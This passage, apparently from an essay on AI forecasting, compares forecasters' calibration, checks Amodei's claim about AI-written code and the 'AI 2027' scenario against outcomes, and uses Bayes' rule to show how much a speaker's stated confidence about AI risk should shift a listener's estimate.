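The forecasters were worse at judging AI's effects outside the laboratory. Only 58 per cent of their ranges contained the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had also been much too pessimistic about revenue, though somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

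The 81 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from hundreds of ranges but only five outcomes. If one more model had done unexpectedly well in December, many ranges would have missed the result at once. Most of the volunteers found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI, and those who chose to give ranges may be the ones who think most carefully about uncertainty, so their results can't be generalised to columnists or investors.

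### Amodei's forecast about code

Laboratory leaders rarely enter forecasting contests, but they make predictions in public. In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

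Seven months later, the AI safety organization Redwood Research checked the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), charitably taking it to be about Anthropic's own code, and concluded that it had probably failed. AI was writing about 90 per cent of the code on a minority of teams, but across the company its share of merged code, meaning code that staff had accepted into the shared codebase, was more like 50 per cent. Including short, single-use scripts might have brought the figure closer to 90.

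One miss can't show that Amodei is badly calibrated. Redwood's post interprets him as about 65 per cent sure of success within six months, and a perfectly calibrated person with that confidence will be wrong about a third of the time. The post's greater concern is that he later told an interviewer the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams". A forecaster's own account is therefore not enough to score a past forecast, particularly when the forecaster runs the company concerned.

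The sceptical side of this dispute has a weakness too. Redwood's writer had predicted that Amodei would be wrong, and estimated that a full set of the writer's own probabilities would have scored slightly more than one bit better than Amodei's, meaning they would have given the actual result slightly more than twice as much probability. But the writer hadn't published those probabilities beforehand, so this advantage is partly a reconstruction.

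Later events make the forecast look early rather than absurd. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI had written all his code for more than two months, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Amodei's date was wrong even on the charitable reading, but by then someone who had expected the share to stay small would have been further from the truth.

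In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin may be fair for a forecast over a decade, but nearly any result would fall within it for a forecast of three to six months.

Anthropic has also said it expects powerful AI, able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6 per cent. When a bold forecast fails, that supports its doubters less than its success would count against them. If Anthropic's "expects" means an even chance, for example, a miss would favour Redwood by a factor of less than two, whereas a hit would favour Anthropic by a factor of more than eight.

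### "AI 2027" and the sceptics

The scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, described month by month how AI could automate its own development and become superintelligent. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His co-author Eli Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had tried to make it as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so it would be unfair to judge the scenario as if its authors had been sure of every event.

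The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that measurable progress went at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

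The overall figure depended considerably on how the authors combined the results. The 65 per cent comes from averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and taking their median gives 84, partly because seven of them were about computing power. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 104 per cent of the pace in one version of their model, but at 66 per cent of the pace in a graph they originally published, which contained an error. They disclosed all of this, and anyone can check their spreadsheet, but an unfriendly grader could still have reached a lower score from the same facts.

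AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group writes that it feels "somewhat more confident" because its modelling and evidence have improved. That is a good reason, but because the dates have hardly changed, the added confidence is hard to test until they arrive.

Sceptics have been both right and wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him correct. She also marked one of her own sceptical predictions as false. In 2023 she had expected that an AI would still fail at some simple word puzzle like the one she described, and she admits she underestimated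 the models.

Taylor evaluated a dozen predictions about 2025, and nine of them failed because the forecasters expected too much of AI. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. She warns that she chose the predictions for convenience, and that people who expect a lot of AI are more likely to make striking near-term predictions. The institute's panels underestimated AI instead, because the institute chose the questions and asked everybody. Readers who saw only one of these sources would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people overestimate AI, depending on which one they saw.

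A sceptic can also succeed without much insight, because someone who predicts that nothing dramatic will happen by December will usually be right, just as the formula predicting no change did well in the 2022 tournament. Marcus deserves more credit because he named specific tasks and a limit.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

In its 2022 tournament, the institute found no sign that people who were better at forecasting things like benchmark scores were more or less worried about catastrophe. It divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the main risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, and luck must have helped to decide who ended up in the top quarter, so the true link could be somewhat stronger.

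The result was similar among the volunteers who forecast 2025. Those who expected machines to do all human work by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, and the small difference could easily have been chance. One explanation, from Epoch AI's post, is that two people may expect the same scores but disagree about what they mean for the real world, as Lifland and the entrepreneur Ege Erdil do. Forecasts of catastrophe involve further disagreements about AI's aims, the safeguards and how governments would respond, which benchmark scores don't settle.

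Even forecasts that seem more directly about danger are hard to score. Early in 2025 Brundage predicted that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, would probably arrive that year. Taylor judged this "likely false" because she saw no strong sign of it, but a model could have that ability without anyone using it. The median volunteer in the survey about 2025 gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high by the end of the year. OpenAI did raise it, but the company sets that level itself, so the volunteers were partly forecasting its decision.

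Catastrophe itself can't provide a track record, because the formula that predicts no change would get extinction right every year until the last one. A decade without a catastrophe would also hardly favour either camp in the institute's 2023 collaboration. The two camps ended with median estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2100. If the 20 per cent were spread evenly over the period, the worried camp would still give any ten years about a 97 per cent chance of passing safely, and the sceptics would give nearly 100.

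Forecasts of general AI are somewhat easier to score, but most of the predicted dates have not yet arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, but leaves open whether the researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 estimate dates from 2023, when it was 24 years away. Surveying the same people repeatedly, as the institute now does, should eventually help to distinguish between these explanations.

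### What to infer when somebody is sure

Listeners therefore have to judge confident claims about catastrophe without a record to go by. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows what they would need to know. It starts with the odds the listener gives the claim before hearing the speaker:

*new odds* = *old odds* × (how often such people are sure when the claim is true ÷ how often they are sure when it is false)

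In an invented example, a listener gives a claim about AI a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A speaker then says they are sure it is true. People in the speaker's group say they are sure of such claims 60 per cent of the time when the claims are true and 50 per cent of the time when they are false. Dividing 60 by 50 gives 1.2, so the listener's odds rise only slightly, to 1.2 to 9, or about 12 per cent.

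The same statement is much stronger evidence if the speaker comes from a group whose members declare themselves sure in 20 per cent of cases when the claim is true and 4 per cent when it is false. The ratio is then 5, so the new odds are 5 to 9 and the listener moves to about 36 per cent.

A group's confidence is informative if the group is sure more often when a claim is true than when it is false, however cautious its members are. A group that was sure 4 per cent of the time whether or not the claim was true would be very cautious, but its confidence would be worthless. A bolder group that was sure in 90 per cent of true cases and 18 per cent of false ones would have a ratio of 5, the same as a group that was sure in 20 per cent of true cases and 4 per cent of false ones. The bolder group's members would say they were sure more than four times as often, and their confidence would move a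 listener just as far.

In both of the original examples, hearing that someone is not sure is only weak evidence against the claim. If the speaker belongs to the 60-and-50 group, the listener's estimate falls from 10 to about 8 per cent. It also falls to about 8 per cent if the speaker belongs to the 20-and-4 group, because members of that group are usually unsure even when the claim is true. Engineers' uncertainty about a danger is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it when engineers are seldom certain of anything.

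The number of speakers can also mislead. Ten people from the 60-and-50 group who had each considered the claim independently would together move the listener to about 41 per cent, but if nine of them were repeating the tenth, the listener should stay at 12 per cent. If a television programme invites only people who are sure, the audience will see a confident guest whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is then 1, so the guest's confidence should not change anyone's estimate.

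A speaker's distance from the research is useful only for guessing these rates. A listener can do this by asking what would have made the speaker less sure. An evaluator who ran a test would have seen a bad result if there had been one, so the evaluator's confidence depends at least partly on the facts. A commentator who read a headline might have been just as sure of the same conclusion whatever the test had found, which brings the ratio close to 1. Making this guess is a listener's best use of MacKenzie's curve, but the record of actual forecasts should replace the guess wherever one exists. The volunteers who forecast 2025 had earned some trust in their ranges for benchmark scores despite their distance from the research, but not in their ranges for revenue.

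### Discounting the speaker and ignoring the argument

Explaining why someone is confident, even accurately, doesn't show whether their argument is right. Someone who knows about the certainty trough could use it to dismiss almost anyone confident, by saying that a commentator hasn't seen the evidence, an engineer has spent too long among colleagues who agree, or a critic has a grudge against the companies.

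The Bayesian example applies when a speaker declares confidence without giving a reason. If the speaker gives a reason that the listener can check, the listener should check it, and after that the speaker's confidence adds little. Redwood's post on Amodei is a good model. It mentions that he had an incentive to make progress seem fast, but its case rests on how much merged code AI had written, and his incentive had no bearing on whether that share was really 90 per cent.

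Discounting a speaker's view by their position on the curve is more defensible when the listener can't follow the argument, as most people can't with most technical claims. Even then, it is easy to cheat, because someone like Hinton fits several positions and a listener who dislikes his conclusion will be tempted to pick the one that discredits him most. It would help to decide on the discount before hearing the conclusion, and to ask whether someone in the same job who was equally sure of the opposite would get the same discount.

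### Doubt as a reason to wait or to hurry

Both sides of a policy argument can also misuse the doubts of people close to the research. At the 2025 event where he made his forecast about code, Amodei said that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". Supporters of delay could quote this to show that companies are releasing products they don't understand, while supporters of speed could quote it to show that companies can only learn by releasing them. Despite his doubts about present models, Amodei said at the same event that he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners within a few years.

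Doubt about the risk isn't enough to choose between delay and speed, because the choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In another invented example, a delay would do 10 units of harm and a catastrophe 1,000, and the delay would halve the chance of catastrophe. The delay is then worthwhile if that chance is above 2 per cent. An engineer says that the chance is somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent. The supporter of delay focuses on the 10 and the supporter of speed on the 1, and both can truthfully say that the engineer agrees with them. More testing would help them to agree only if it moved the engineer's whole range to one side of 2 per cent and they had already accepted the same estimates of harm.
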